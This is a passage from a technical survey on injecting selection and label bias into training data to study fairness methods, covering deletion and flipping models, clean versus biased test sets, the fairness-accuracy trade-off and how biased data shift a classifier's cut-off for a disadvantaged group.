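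For random under-representation, Ceccon and colleagues remove a share u of group B, so β_pos = β_neg = 1 − u. They also flip a share f of the group's positive labels, where f is the same parameter as ν. Both u and f take the values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and another experiment combines f = 0 or 0.2 with keeping or removing the whole group. The settings u = 1 and f = 1 are just outside Blum and Stangl's model, which requires some of group B to remain and some of its positives to keep their labels.

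Real populations have more than one disadvantaged group, and people can belong to several. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) gives each group its own retention rate for positives. For example, a dataset might lose 30% of its positive examples from women and 60% of those from older applicants. For people in only one of the groups, that group's rate works the same way as β_pos.

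Legast and colleagues use data with an underlying score, such as an exam grade, which allows them to delete people in finer ways. In what they call self-selection, a share p_u of group B disappears, and people with lower scores are more likely to go:

P(deleted | score s, group B) falls as s rises, and averages p_u over the group

The motivating example is a job in a male-dominated field, where less qualified women are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men. Low scorers mostly have negative labels, so their absence removes more negatives than positives and makes group B look better than it is. Suppose that 500 of the 2,500 members of group B in the worked example opt out, 100 of them positive and 400 negative. The average retention rates are then β_pos = 0.9 and β_neg = 0.73, and the recorded base rate rises from 40% to 45%. Applying these averages reproduces the counts but not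 which people are missing, because β_pos and β_neg don't depend on scores.

Malicious selection imitates someone who picks records to make two groups look different. It deletes positives from group B and negatives from group A at the same rate:

P(kept | positive, group B) = P(kept | negative, group A) = 1 − p_u

Everyone else stays in the data. In group B, malicious selection is ordinary under-representation bias with β_pos = 1 − p_u and β_neg = 1, but the under-representation model has no parameter for group A, whose data it assumes to be clean. With p_u = 0.5, group B's base rate in the worked example falls to 25%, while group A loses 2,250 of its 4,500 negatives and its base rate rises from 40% to 57%. The resulting gap is 32 points, compared with 15 if only group B had lost examples.

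"Selection bias" can therefore mean a procedure that lowers group B's base rate, raises it, or leaves it unchanged. A result about one of these procedures should not be treated as a result about the others.

### Other ways to change labels

Legast and colleagues create label bias by lowering scores, an approach they adapted from Baumann and colleagues' generator. With G again 1 for group B and 0 for everyone else, each person's biased score is

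S_b = S − β_l × G × scale + noise

where scale is half the distance between the highest and lowest scores in the data, and β_l runs from 0 to 1. A second parameter, β_n, sets the amount of noise. The recorded label is positive if S_b reaches the usual pass mark.

On an exam with scores from 0 to 20 and a pass mark of 10, the scale is 10, so β_l = 0.2 takes two marks off every member of group B. Leaving noise aside, a student in that group with 11 now fails and one with 15 still passes. If 30% of the passing members of group B scored below 12, the average ν is 30%. If 10% did, the same β_l gives an average ν of 10%. The conversion from β_l to ν therefore depends on the distribution of scores, and it again matches only the number of wrong labels. The formula also adds noise to both groups, so a few labels change in group A, and some people who failed now pass.

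The noise is necessary when scores take only a few values. The online courses in Legast and colleagues' data have four possible results (distinction, pass, fail and withdrawn), which they converted to numbers. Without noise, a small penalty would change no labels, and a slightly larger one would fail every member of group B who had earned a pass without distinction. They use twice as much noise for these courses (β_n = 0.2) as for the exam grades (0.1).

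In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) place label errors near the classification boundary, where either label is plausible. They built one of their artificial medical datasets this way to test a mitigation method that changes labels in the same region. They give no formula, but a simple rule could use η(x), the probability that a person with features x has a positive label in the original data (this is not Blum and Stangl's η, which appears here as δ). The rule flips a positive label in group B with probability ν₀ if η(x) is within a distance w of one half, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If 300 of group B's 1,000 positives fall in that band and ν₀ = 0.5, the rule flips 150 labels on average. Ordinary label bias with ν = 0.15 flips the same number on average but spreads them across all 1,000 positives.

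No choice of ν can reproduce this concentration on borderline cases, because Blum and Stangl's model has none. In their model, η(x) is 1 − δ for everyone h\* accepts and δ for everyone it rejects. The model differs from the score penalty for the same reason.

Some researchers fix the result of the flipping instead of its rate. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) flips labels until the training data show a chosen association between group and label. The flip rate then depends on the group's original base rate. Reaching a base rate of 20% by flipping alone requires ν = 0.5 if the group starts at 40%, but only ν = 0.2 if it starts at 25%. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) reports its flips as 10% of the training labels. In the worked example, that would be 1,000 labels, which is also the number of positives in group B, so ν would be 1 if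 all the flips fell on those positives. One of the paper's two methods chooses the flips that damage accuracy most, so it models sabotage more than prejudice.

### The validation set, repeated draws and seeds

A validation set is the data a researcher uses to tune a model, for instance by choosing the score a person needs for approval. Ceccon and colleagues corrupt it along with the training set. Legast and colleagues use a validation set only for post-processing, and theirs is also corrupted. This is realistic, since a company with biased records has no better data for tuning its model.

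A clean validation set can undo much of the injected bias. Suppose a researcher sets group B's cut-off so that the share approved matches the share with positive labels in the validation set. In the worked example, that share is 40%, the correct figure, with clean validation data and 20% with corrupted data. Some methods are designed to use clean data. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* notes that a competing method, FR-Train, relies on a separate clean validation set. Comparing such a method with one that uses only biased records partly measures the value of the extra data.

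At extreme settings, corrupting the validation set may leave one group with no positives or no negatives in that set. Some post-processing methods then fail to produce a model. Legast and colleagues mark these cases on their graphs if a method failed on more than half of the splits, which is better than averaging over the splits that worked without reporting the failures.

The split also needs care if group B is small. Ceccon and colleagues normally put 10% of the data in the test set, but they use 15% for a dataset of skin photographs in which only 14% of patients have dark skin.

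A study that increases the bias in stages can either choose new people to affect at each level or add to those already chosen. Legast and colleagues nest their deletions, so anyone missing at one level is also missing at all higher levels, but they draw label bias afresh at each level. Suppose a program flips 20% and then 30% of 1,000 positive labels. With fresh draws, only about 60 of the 200 people affected at the lower level are also among the 300 affected at the higher level. With nested draws, all 200 are, so any difference between models trained at the two levels comes from the additional 100 flips and the randomness of training.

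To nest the bias levels, give every member of group B two random numbers between 0 and 1 at the start of each run, and use the same numbers at every level. Delete a positive member if their first number is above β_pos, and flip the label of a remaining positive member if their second number is below ν. Because the levels share these numbers, one unlucky draw affects all of them, so a curve from a single seed may be smooth but wrong.

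More seeds solve this only if each one produces new corrupted data. Sharma and colleagues redraw the deletions and flips and retrain the classifiers in each of their five runs. A study that corrupts the data once and then trains ten times measures the variation from training, but not the variation from which people were deleted. When comparing mitigation methods, it makes sense to give every method the same corrupted files within a run.

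### Separating bias from lost data

Deleting people from the training set makes it smaller, which usually makes the model worse no matter who is removed. Blum and Stangl avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data, which isn't possible in an experiment.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the effect of size with a formula for the error in one group. With simplified letters, it is

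error in group ≈ s × n_g^(−p) + t × n^(−q) + c

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, n is the total number of training records, and the other letters are constants. Deleting members of group B lowers both n_g and n. If each group has a separately trained model, t is zero and only the group's own records count. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fitted curves of this type and found that small changes in the data caused large changes in the fit, so the formula is better as a way to think about the problem than as a correction.

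The same nominal bias can remove very different shares of the data from different datasets. Removing 90% of the men deletes 74% of the records in Legast and colleagues' technical course, where men are the majority, and 10% in their social science course.

Their remedy is a control in which they remove the same number of people at random from the whole training set. They ran it on StudentBalanced, and attributed the small loss of fairness that remained after random under-representation to the reduced size of the data. For deletion that depends on the label, a second control is useful. Applied to the deletion step of the worked example, the two controls look like this:

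| Training set | Total | Group B | Group B positives | Group B base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 500 people deleted from everyone | 9,500 | 2,375 | 950 | 40% |
| 500 people deleted from group B | 9,500 | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| 500 positives deleted from group B | 9,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Comparing the trained models from one row to the next therefore shows, in order, the effect of having less data, of having fewer people from group B, and of losing positives in particular. Comparing only the top and bottom rows combines all three effects.

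Another solution is to keep the total number of records constant. Rolf and colleagues do this by choosing how many records to draw from each group. Alloula and colleagues do the same when they adapt already trained models to new data, building 11 training sets of equal size in which a group's share rises from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. However, each record removed from group B must be replaced with one from group A, so the design needs surplus group A data and changes that group's data too. Flipping labels doesn't need this control because it removes no records.

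### Confusing letters and a wrong formula

Papers on injected bias use the same letters for different things:

| Paper | Letter | Meaning | Value for no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Stangl | β | chance that a positive member of group B stays | 1 |
| Legast and colleagues | β_l | size of the penalty on group B's scores | 0 |
| Blum and Stangl | r | group B's share of the population | does not apply |
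| Ceccon and colleagues | r | fraction of group B that stays | 1 |
| Sharma and colleagues | α | smallest combination of group and label divided by the largest | does not apply |
| Rolf and colleagues | α | a group's share of the training set | does not apply |

A β of 0.9 is therefore very mild bias in one paper and nearly the maximum in another. Papers also code the groups differently. For the disadvantaged group, Sharma and colleagues write S = 0, while Legast and colleagues write A = 1, the opposite of what a reader of Blum and Stangl would expect.

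The full paper by Ceccon and colleagues misprints the amount of under-representation as u = r − 1, which would make it negative. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the same study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, gives the correct formula, u = 1 − r.

A second slip in the full paper is easier to repeat. It states that keeping a fraction r of the disadvantaged group multiplies the group's share of the training set by r. That would be true only if other people took the place of those deleted. Since deletion shrinks the total as well, keeping a fraction k of a group whose share is g leaves it with a share of

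kg / (1 − g + kg)

Keeping half of a group that makes up 25% of the data leaves it with a 14.3% share, not the 12.5% obtained by multiplying its original share by the retention rate. The error from multiplying grows with the size of the group. In the technical course, keeping a tenth of the men would leave them as 31% of the students, while multiplying would give 8%. If retention depends on the label, k is the average retention rate, bβ_pos + (1 − b)β_neg, where b is the group's base rate. In the worked example, k is 0.8, which gives the 21% found earlier.

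To reach a chosen share t, a researcher should keep a fraction

k = t(1 − g) / (g(1 − t))

Halving group B's share from 25% to 12.5% therefore means keeping 43% of its members.

### What a study should report

Souligne and colleagues save a file with each of their artificial datasets that records the parameters behind it, and generate the data from a fixed random seed. That is a good habit for any injection study. A reader who wants to repeat the experiment, or convert its settings into another paper's, needs to know:

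- which group is disadvantaged, which label is favourable, and how many people there are in each combination of group and label, before and after injection (these counts alone would expose most of the mistakes described above);
- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and which of them the researcher corrupted;
- the exact rule for deleting people and changing labels, with the order of the steps and whether deletion reads the true or the recorded label;
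- every parameter's meaning, the values it takes, and which value means no bias;
- the number of wrong labels, and whether they are spread evenly or concentrated among people with certain scores or features;
- whether the program draws each person independently or takes a fixed proportion, and whether higher levels of bias include the people affected at lower ones;
- the number of repetitions, and whether each one redraws the split, the injection or only the randomness in training;
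- the size-matched control, for any study that deletes people;
- settings at which a method failed to produce a classifier;
- the code, the seeds and, where privacy allows, a list of the records deleted or relabelled in each run.

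## Scoring models against data without the injected bias

A researcher who injects bias into training data must leave the test set unchanged, because a corrupted test set produces misleading scores even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels every member of groups A and B correctly. Both groups have a base rate of 40%, and the test set contains 1,000 members of group B, 400 of them truly positive. The table gives the classifier's scores on group B if someone relabels a quarter of the group's positives as negative, or deletes half of them.

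| Test set | Group B members | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share predicted positive | Gap from group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0 |
| A quarter of positives flipped | 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 14% | 40% | 0 |
| Half of positives deleted | 800 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 15 points |

On the test set with flipped labels, the classifier still predicts positive for the 100 people whose labels changed, which now counts as an error for each of them. These people make up 14% of the 700 recorded negatives, so the classifier appears to violate equalised odds. Its demographic parity gap is still zero because that measure uses only the predictions, not the recorded labels.

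On the test set with deletions, every remaining label is correct, so accuracy and both error rates look perfect. But only 200 of the 800 people left in group B are positive, so the classifier seems to approve group B far less often than group A. Someone who took this for discrimination and raised group B's approval rate to 40% would approve 320 people, 120 of whom should have been refused.

Most classifiers do make mistakes. Let t and f be a classifier's true and false positive rates in group B on the original test. In Blum and Stangl's model, flips fall at random among the positives, so the people who keep their positive labels are a fair sample and the true positive rate stays at t, apart from chance. With b again the group's base rate, the false positive rate becomes

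(bνt + (1 − b)f) / (bν + 1 − b)

With t = 80%, f = 10%, b = 0.4 and ν = 0.25, the measured false positive rate doubles to 20%, and accuracy in group B drops from 86% to 80%. Deleting half the positives instead changes neither error rate, but it raises accuracy from 86% to 87.5% because the classifier is better at recognising negatives than positives, and negatives now make up more of the test set.

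A test set with flipped labels can also give a bad classifier a high score. A classifier that wrongly rejected the 100 people whose labels were flipped, but judged everyone else correctly, would score 100% on that test while turning away a quarter of group B's good candidates. No model could learn to do this if the flips were random, but one could if they followed a pattern, such as a penalty that fails borderline students.

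In one example from their sandbox, Akpinar and colleagues deleted members of one group from the training data, then applied a mitigation method that removes correlations between group membership and the other features. On biased data, the method seemed to improve the model more as the bias increased, but accuracy on the original data hardly improved. They warn that anyone who looked only at the scores on the biased data could be "lulled into a false sense of progress".

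### The same models on two test sets

Legast and colleagues measured these distortions by scoring each model twice, once on the original test set and once on a version with the same type of bias as the training data. They did this for all four of their student datasets, with bias levels from 0 to 0.9. They trained random forests, decision trees and neural networks, without mitigation and with eight mitigation procedures.

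They used five measures. Three are accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equalised odds gap, which they define as the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. The other two compare individuals. Balanced conditioned consistency measures how often people get the same prediction as the five people most similar to them in features other than group membership. The generalised entropy index gives each person a benefit of 0 if the model wrongly rejects them, 1 if its prediction is correct and 2 if it wrongly accepts them, then measures how unequal those benefits are.

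| Measure | Uses recorded labels | Effect of label bias in the test | Effect of selection bias in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | distorts it | distorts it |
| Equalised odds gap | yes | distorts it | distorts it, but less |
| Generalised entropy index | yes | distorts it | distorts it |
| Demographic parity gap | no | none | distorts it |
| Balanced conditioned consistency | no | none | distorts it, but less |

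Label bias keeps the same people in the test set and changes only their labels, so measures based on predictions alone were identical with and without the bias. Selection bias changes which people are in the test set and affected all five measures, though its largest errors were smaller than those from label bias.

The direction of the error in the parity gap depended on which candidates were missing from the data. Self-selection removes mostly weak candidates from group B, so those who remain deserve approval at a higher rate than the full group, and models looked fairer to group B than they were. Malicious selection removes good candidates from group B and weak ones from group A, which made models look less fair than they were.

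By the calculation above, malicious selection should not change the equalised odds gap, because deleting people at random within each label does not affect the error rates. The small distortions that Legast and colleagues found there may be mostly due to chance, since heavy deletion leaves few people from whom to estimate a rate. Self-selection, by contrast, should affect the error rates, because the negatives who remain are closer to the pass mark and easier to mistake for positives.

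These distortions were large enough to reverse conclusions about mitigation methods. With label bias in the technical course, two versions of reject option classification were among the best methods on the original test but looked poor on the biased one. Reject option classification changes a model's least confident predictions in favour of group B and against group A. Relabelling borderline training records, hiding group membership from the model, and adjusting its outputs to satisfy equalised odds all looked good on the biased test but lost a lot of accuracy on the original.

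Under malicious selection, the methods that did best on the original test had biased scores close to those of a model without mitigation. The methods that brought the measured parity gap near zero had over-corrected and now disadvantaged group A. Legast and colleagues looked for a way to infer a model's true performance from its biased scores and concluded that their results did not provide one.

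### The fair world

Legast and colleagues take their approach to evaluation, the fair world framework, from *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024). Favier and colleagues contrast it with an older view, the legal constraint framework, which treats a fairness criterion as a rule imposed from outside. Under that view, a developer looks for the most accurate classifier that obeys the rule and expects to lose some accuracy. Under the fair world framework, the developer assumes that the criterion already holds in an underlying world, and that a biased process has distorted the available data. A good method uses that data to find a classifier that is accurate in the underlying world. Meeting the criterion is not enough, since a method could equalise approval rates by approving the wrong members of group B.

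Favier and colleagues consider two kinds of fair world. In one, labels are independent of group membership, so base rates are equal. In the other, two people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, but base rates can differ because the groups' features differ. They call the second kind "We're All Equal", but Legast and colleagues use that name for the first kind, as do several other papers on this question.

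They also proved why the parity gap behaves as it does. Label bias leaves everyone's features and group unchanged, so a given model has the same gap on either version of a large dataset. Deletion that depends on the label multiplies the odds of a positive label in group B by β_pos/β_neg. In the example at the start of this section, odds of 400 to 600 become 200 to 600. If such deletion hurts only one group, even the correct model has a parity gap on the biased data, unless the features carry no information about the label. A method that forces the gap on the biased data to zero will therefore not select the correct model.

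### Is the trade-off an artefact of biased labels?

The usual argument that fairness reduces accuracy relies on accuracy measured on the available data. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested what happens to this trade-off when models are scored on the original labels, from before bias was injected. For one of their datasets, COMPAS, they treated the records of reoffending as correct, dropped some records so that both groups had the same base rate, and then injected label bias. They trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised unequal approval rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the original ones.

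In their wider comparison, the fair classifiers' advantage over an ordinary one grew as label bias increased. Selection bias was harder to handle. When they removed positive members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, two of the three fairness methods over-corrected, which the theorem from Favier and colleagues later explained. The third avoided this by measuring approval rates on extra unlabelled data without selection bias.

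The same reversal occurs when people rather than a formula produce the wrong labels. The experiments in *ABCFair* included Portuguese school data labelled with both volunteers' guesses and real exam results. Making models fairer lowered their accuracy when they were tested against the guesses but raised it when they were tested against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results. Legast and colleagues also found that several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the original test sets, where demographic parity and equalised odds always improved together.

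In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) analyze the question mathematically. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features describe group B less well. In their example, candidates take an exam, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified candidates average 4 points in both groups, while unqualified ones average 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The standard deviation around each average is 1, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified candidates less clearly in group B.

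The most accurate cut-off for each group is halfway between the averages for its qualified and unqualified candidates, at 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B. With these cut-offs, the employer misses 2.3% of the qualified candidates in group A and 6.7% in group B, which violates equal opportunity. Lowering group B's cut-off to 2 equalises the miss rates, but 16% of its unqualified candidates now pass, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

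Dutta and colleagues proved that there is always some ideal version of group B's data on which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified candidates in group B would average 0, as they do in group A, instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 would then be best for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3% in each and no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against such ideal data.

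The theorem proves only that such ideal data can exist. Dutta and colleagues point out that other ideal versions may fit equally well, and they assume that there is no trade-off in the world of people's true abilities. The proof gives an employer who believes the exam scores are accurate no reason to change that belief.

### What the argument assumes

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) raised a similar objection. The reviewer wrote that if the labels are fair and correct, there is clearly no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since a perfectly accurate classifier would also be perfectly fair. If the labels are biased, the trade-off is only with accuracy "as measured on incorrect and biased data". The reviewer thought most researchers already knew which case they were in, and that the paper risked attacking a straw man. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer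 conceded that the field might be more confused about label bias than the review had suggested.

Wick and colleagues admit that their result can seem to "beg the question", because they assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness criterion and then find that fairness brings a classifier closer to those labels. They reply that the assumption made improvement possible but did not guarantee it, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies demographic parity but is not accurate. Their experiments on selection bias support this reply, because two fairness methods failed there even though the assumption held. But the result still depends mostly on the assumption, and they acknowledge that their conclusions don't apply where it is false.

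In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) state the assumption most explicitly. In their fair world, group membership has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. Base rates are therefore equal by design, and both the trade-off and the conflicts between fairness criteria disappear. They write that one can justify this morally by presuming that the real differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

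Those two causes affect accuracy differently. Correcting measurement bias, such as good borrowers recorded as defaulters, helps a bank predict who repays. Under historical bias, the extra defaults recorded in the data really happened, so a classifier that is accurate in the fair world will be wrong about some of the bank's actual borrowers. There may be good reasons to lend to them anyway, but someone will have to bear the losses, and calling the classifier accurate hides them.

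Data can sometimes rule out label bias as the full explanation for a gap between groups. Favier and colleagues give a small example with 63 men and 37 women, in which 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate is positive and every man with only a bachelor's degree is negative, so the men's labels cannot have been flipped at random. If the bias flipped women's positive labels at one rate regardless of their features, that rate is at most a third, because 6 of the 9 women with doctorates are still positive. Undoing flips at a rate of one third raises the women's base rate only to 41%, so label bias of this kind cannot explain the whole gap.

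The check treats observed shares as exact probabilities, though the groups are too small to justify this, and it fails if the bias depends on people's features. No such check exists for selection bias. Favier and colleagues proved that some set of retention rates can always turn equal base rates into the recorded ones, so we cannot rule out from the labels and features alone that the entire gap comes from missing people. That would take other evidence, such as a survey of who applied.

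In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), Cooper and Abrams argue that describing fairness and accuracy as a trade-off brings in unexamined moral assumptions, such as the idea that strict mathematical equality can represent fairness. They ask researchers to state such assumptions first. This applies equally to researchers who say the trade-off disappears, because they have to decide which gaps between groups are unjust before they can say which labels are correct.

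### When base rates really differ

If base rates differ in the original data, demographic parity has a cost that no training method can avoid. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier satisfying demographic parity must obey

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between the base rates

If 60% of a group is positive and a classifier approves 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and the share approved. Demographic parity requires approving the same share of both groups, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the Adult dataset, the base rates are 31% and 11%, so the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and at least one group must have an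 error rate of 10% or more. Overall accuracy can still be high if that group is small.

Demographic parity can still improve accuracy if the training labels are bad enough. Suppose each group has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 in group A and 500 in group B would repay, and the lender can rank them perfectly. The records wrongly list a share ν of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, starting with the lowest-ranked. A model that copies the records rejects 500ν good borrowers. A model that approves the top 600 in each group accepts all 500 good borrowers in group B and 100 applicants who would default. It makes 100 errors whatever ν is, the minimum possible under Zhao and Gordon's bound. Parity therefore raises accuracy if ν is above 20% and lowers it if ν is smaller.

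When Wick and colleagues repeated their COMPAS experiment without equalising the base rates, fairness lowered accuracy on the original labels when there was little label bias and raised it once there was enough. Whether fairness improves accuracy on a benchmark with unequal base rates therefore depends on how much bias the researcher injects.

Equalised odds and equal opportunity impose no such minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies both whatever the base rates are. But real classifiers are imperfect, and Akpinar and colleagues note that the Bayes optimal classifier may violate equalised odds when base rates differ, as it did in the earlier calculation for Adult. Enforcing equalised odds then lowers accuracy even on correct labels. The exam example from Dutta and colleagues shows that this can also happen with equal base rates if the features describe one group less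 well.

Better information reduces this loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues proved that an extra feature makes a group's labels easier to separate if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In their exam example, they add a second, weaker score for group B that averages 1 for unqualified candidates and 2 for qualified ones. This lowers group B's error rate under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%. However, no extra feature can lower the minimum loss of accuracy under demographic parity, because that minimum depends only on the base rates.

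## What injected bias does to a classifier trained without correction

Injected bias changes the chance of a positive label that a classifier learns for members of group B, and so changes the standard they have to meet. The most accurate classifier on the original data accepts a person if η(x), their true chance of a positive label, is at least one half. A classifier trained on the biased data without correction also accepts at one half, but it uses the chance recorded in that data. Sharma and Amit Deshpande derived the relation between the true chance and the recorded one.

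### How the cut-off moves

Suppose 100 members of group B have identical files and 60 of them would repay a loan, so η(x) = 0.6. A lender with correct records would approve all 100. With β_pos = 1/3, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0.2, deletion leaves 20 of the 60 who would repay and all 40 who wouldn't, and relabelling marks 4 of those 20 as defaulters. The records now contain 16 repayments among 60 people, or 27%, so a classifier trained on them rejects everyone with that file.

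The same steps work for any starting chance:

recorded chance = (1 − ν)β_pos η(x) / (β_pos η(x) + β_neg(1 − η(x)))

Only the ratio of the two retention rates matters. Writing c for β_neg/β_pos gives the form that Sharma uses:

recorded chance = (1 − ν)η(x) / ((1 − c)η(x) + c)

Setting this to at least one half and rearranging gives the true chance that a member of group B now needs:

η(x) ≥ c / (c + 1 − 2ν)

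The cut-off for group A stays at one half. The formula assumes plenty of data, a learner that can tell who belongs to group B, and a model flexible enough to fit each group separately. If ν is above one half, the classifier labels no one in group B positive, because even a person certain to be positive has a less than one-half chance of being recorded as positive.

The table applies the formula to several injections. Parameters omitted from a row have their no-bias values. The last two columns describe an invented group B whose members' true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that group, a cut-off of T gives a true positive rate of 1 − T² and an error rate of (T² + (1 − T)²)/2 on the original data.

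| Injection | c | Lowest η(x) accepted | True positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| β_pos = β_neg = 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| ν = 0.2 | 1 | 0.625 | 61% | 27% |
| β_pos = 1/3 | 3 | 0.75 | 44% | 31% |
| β_pos = 1/3 and ν = 0.2 | 3 | 0.83 | 31% | 36% |
| ν = 0.6 | 1 | nobody | 0% | 50% |
| β_neg = 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 94% | 31% |

The second row shows random under-representation. Removing 90% of group B at random leaves c at 1, so the recorded chance equals the true one and the cut-off does not move. Any harm must come from the smaller sample. In the last row, weak candidates are missing, which makes the classifier too lenient towards group B.

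Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative lowers its true positive rate by 14 points but raises its error rate by less than two. The additional people the classifier rejects have a 50% to 62.5% chance of being positive, so rejecting them is wrong only a little more often than accepting them would be. Mild label bias is therefore hard to detect from accuracy.

The gap between recorded base rates does not reliably indicate how far the cut-off moves either. Three of the injections described earlier lower group B's recorded base rate from 40% to 20%. Deletion alone, with β_pos = 0.375, moves the cut-off to 0.73. Deletion with β_pos = 0.5 plus flipping with ν = 0.2 moves it to 0.77. Flipping alone, with ν = 0.5, moves it to 1, which excludes everyone who is not certain to be positive.

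The bias does not change how candidates rank within group B. Sharma proved that the recorded chance rises whenever the true chance does, so the strongest candidate in the group still looks like the strongest. A researcher who checks only how well a model ranks members of group B against each other may find nothing wrong, however harsh the cut-off has become. But the bias does distort comparisons between the groups, so the applicants in the example above, with a true chance of 60%, now rank below a member of group A with a chance of 30%.

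Sharma also covers raters who make mistakes in both directions. If they record a share ε of group B's true negatives as positive, and nobody is missing, the cut-off becomes

(½ − ε) / (1 − ν − ε)

With ν = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.57, compared with 0.625 if raters only mark people down. If the two rates are equal and below one half, the cut-off returns to one half, as expected for purely random errors.

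### When training rejects the whole group

In Blum and Stangl's model, η(x) takes only two values, 1 − δ for the people h\* accepts and δ for the rest. Moving the cut-off therefore changes either no decisions or the decisions for everyone on one side of h\*. If the cut-off rises above 1 − δ, the trained classifier rejects everyone in group B.

In their illustration, δ and β_pos are both 1/3, and h\* accepts half of the group. The cut-off is then 0.75, but the people whom h\* accepts have only a 0.67 chance of being positive, so the trained classifier rejects them too. For example, if group B has 1,800 members, h\* accepts 900, of whom 600 are positive and 300 negative. Deletion leaves 200 of those positives beside the 300 negatives. Of the 900 whom h\* rejects, 300 are positive, and deletion leaves 100 of them.

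| Rule for group B | Errors on the biased data | Errors on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| h\* | 400 of 1,200 (33%) | 600 of 1,800 (33%) |
| Reject everyone | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |

Ordinary training picks a classifier that rejects everyone because it makes fewer errors on the biased data. The good candidates whom h\* would accept have become a minority among people with similar files, even though no record in this example is false. Blum and Stangl point out that flipping labels has the same effect once recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among those people.

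From the cut-off formula, training rejects all of group B when

(1 − δ)β_pos(1 − 2ν) < δβ_neg

The next table gives the limits when only one kind of bias is present and β_neg is 1.

| δ | Deletion alone: share of positives that must remain | Flipping alone: largest share h\* survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 38% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 17% |

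When the features predict the label well, as in the first row, a dataset can lose more than 90% of group B's positives and training will still produce h\*. When the features predict the label poorly, losing a third is enough to make the classifier reject everyone in group B. Blum and Stangl note that if δ is zero, deleting positives does no harm given enough examples, because everyone h\* accepts is then positive, and training on fewer of them still produces the same rule.

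Removing negatives can instead make the classifier accept everyone in group B, which happens with δ = 1/3 and no flipping once β_neg falls below half of β_pos. In Blum and Stangl's proof, an uncorrected classifier has only three possible outcomes in group B. It matches h\*, rejects everyone, or accepts everyone. In real data, people's probabilities of being positive span the full range, so the damage would probably build up gradually, as in the invented group above.

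### Deletion and flipping on eight benchmarks

Ceccon and colleagues measured the damage on seven datasets. They used Adult twice, once with women as group B and once with unmarried people, giving eight pairings of dataset and group. Each record in Crime describes a US community rather than a person, and the favourable label is a low rate of violent crime. In the medical images, the positive label means that a condition is present, which counts as favourable because it leads to treatment.

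They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines on the tabular data, and neural networks on the images. None of the models corrected for bias or had group membership as an input. They ran each setting ten times, and the test sets contained no injected bias. For logistic regression and the neural networks, the table gives the average equal opportunity gap, which is group A's true positive rate minus group B's.

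| Dataset and group B | No bias | 80% of B removed | All of B removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, non-white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
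| German Credit, 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Random deletion had very little effect. On Adult, removing 80% of the women changed the gap by one point, which fits the formula, since c is still 1 and more than 2,000 women remain in the training set. But removing all the women raised the gap to 0.21, as the true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 41%. This may be partly because Adult has a code for "wife", which doesn't appear in training data containing only men, so the model cannot learn that wives in this survey often had high incomes.

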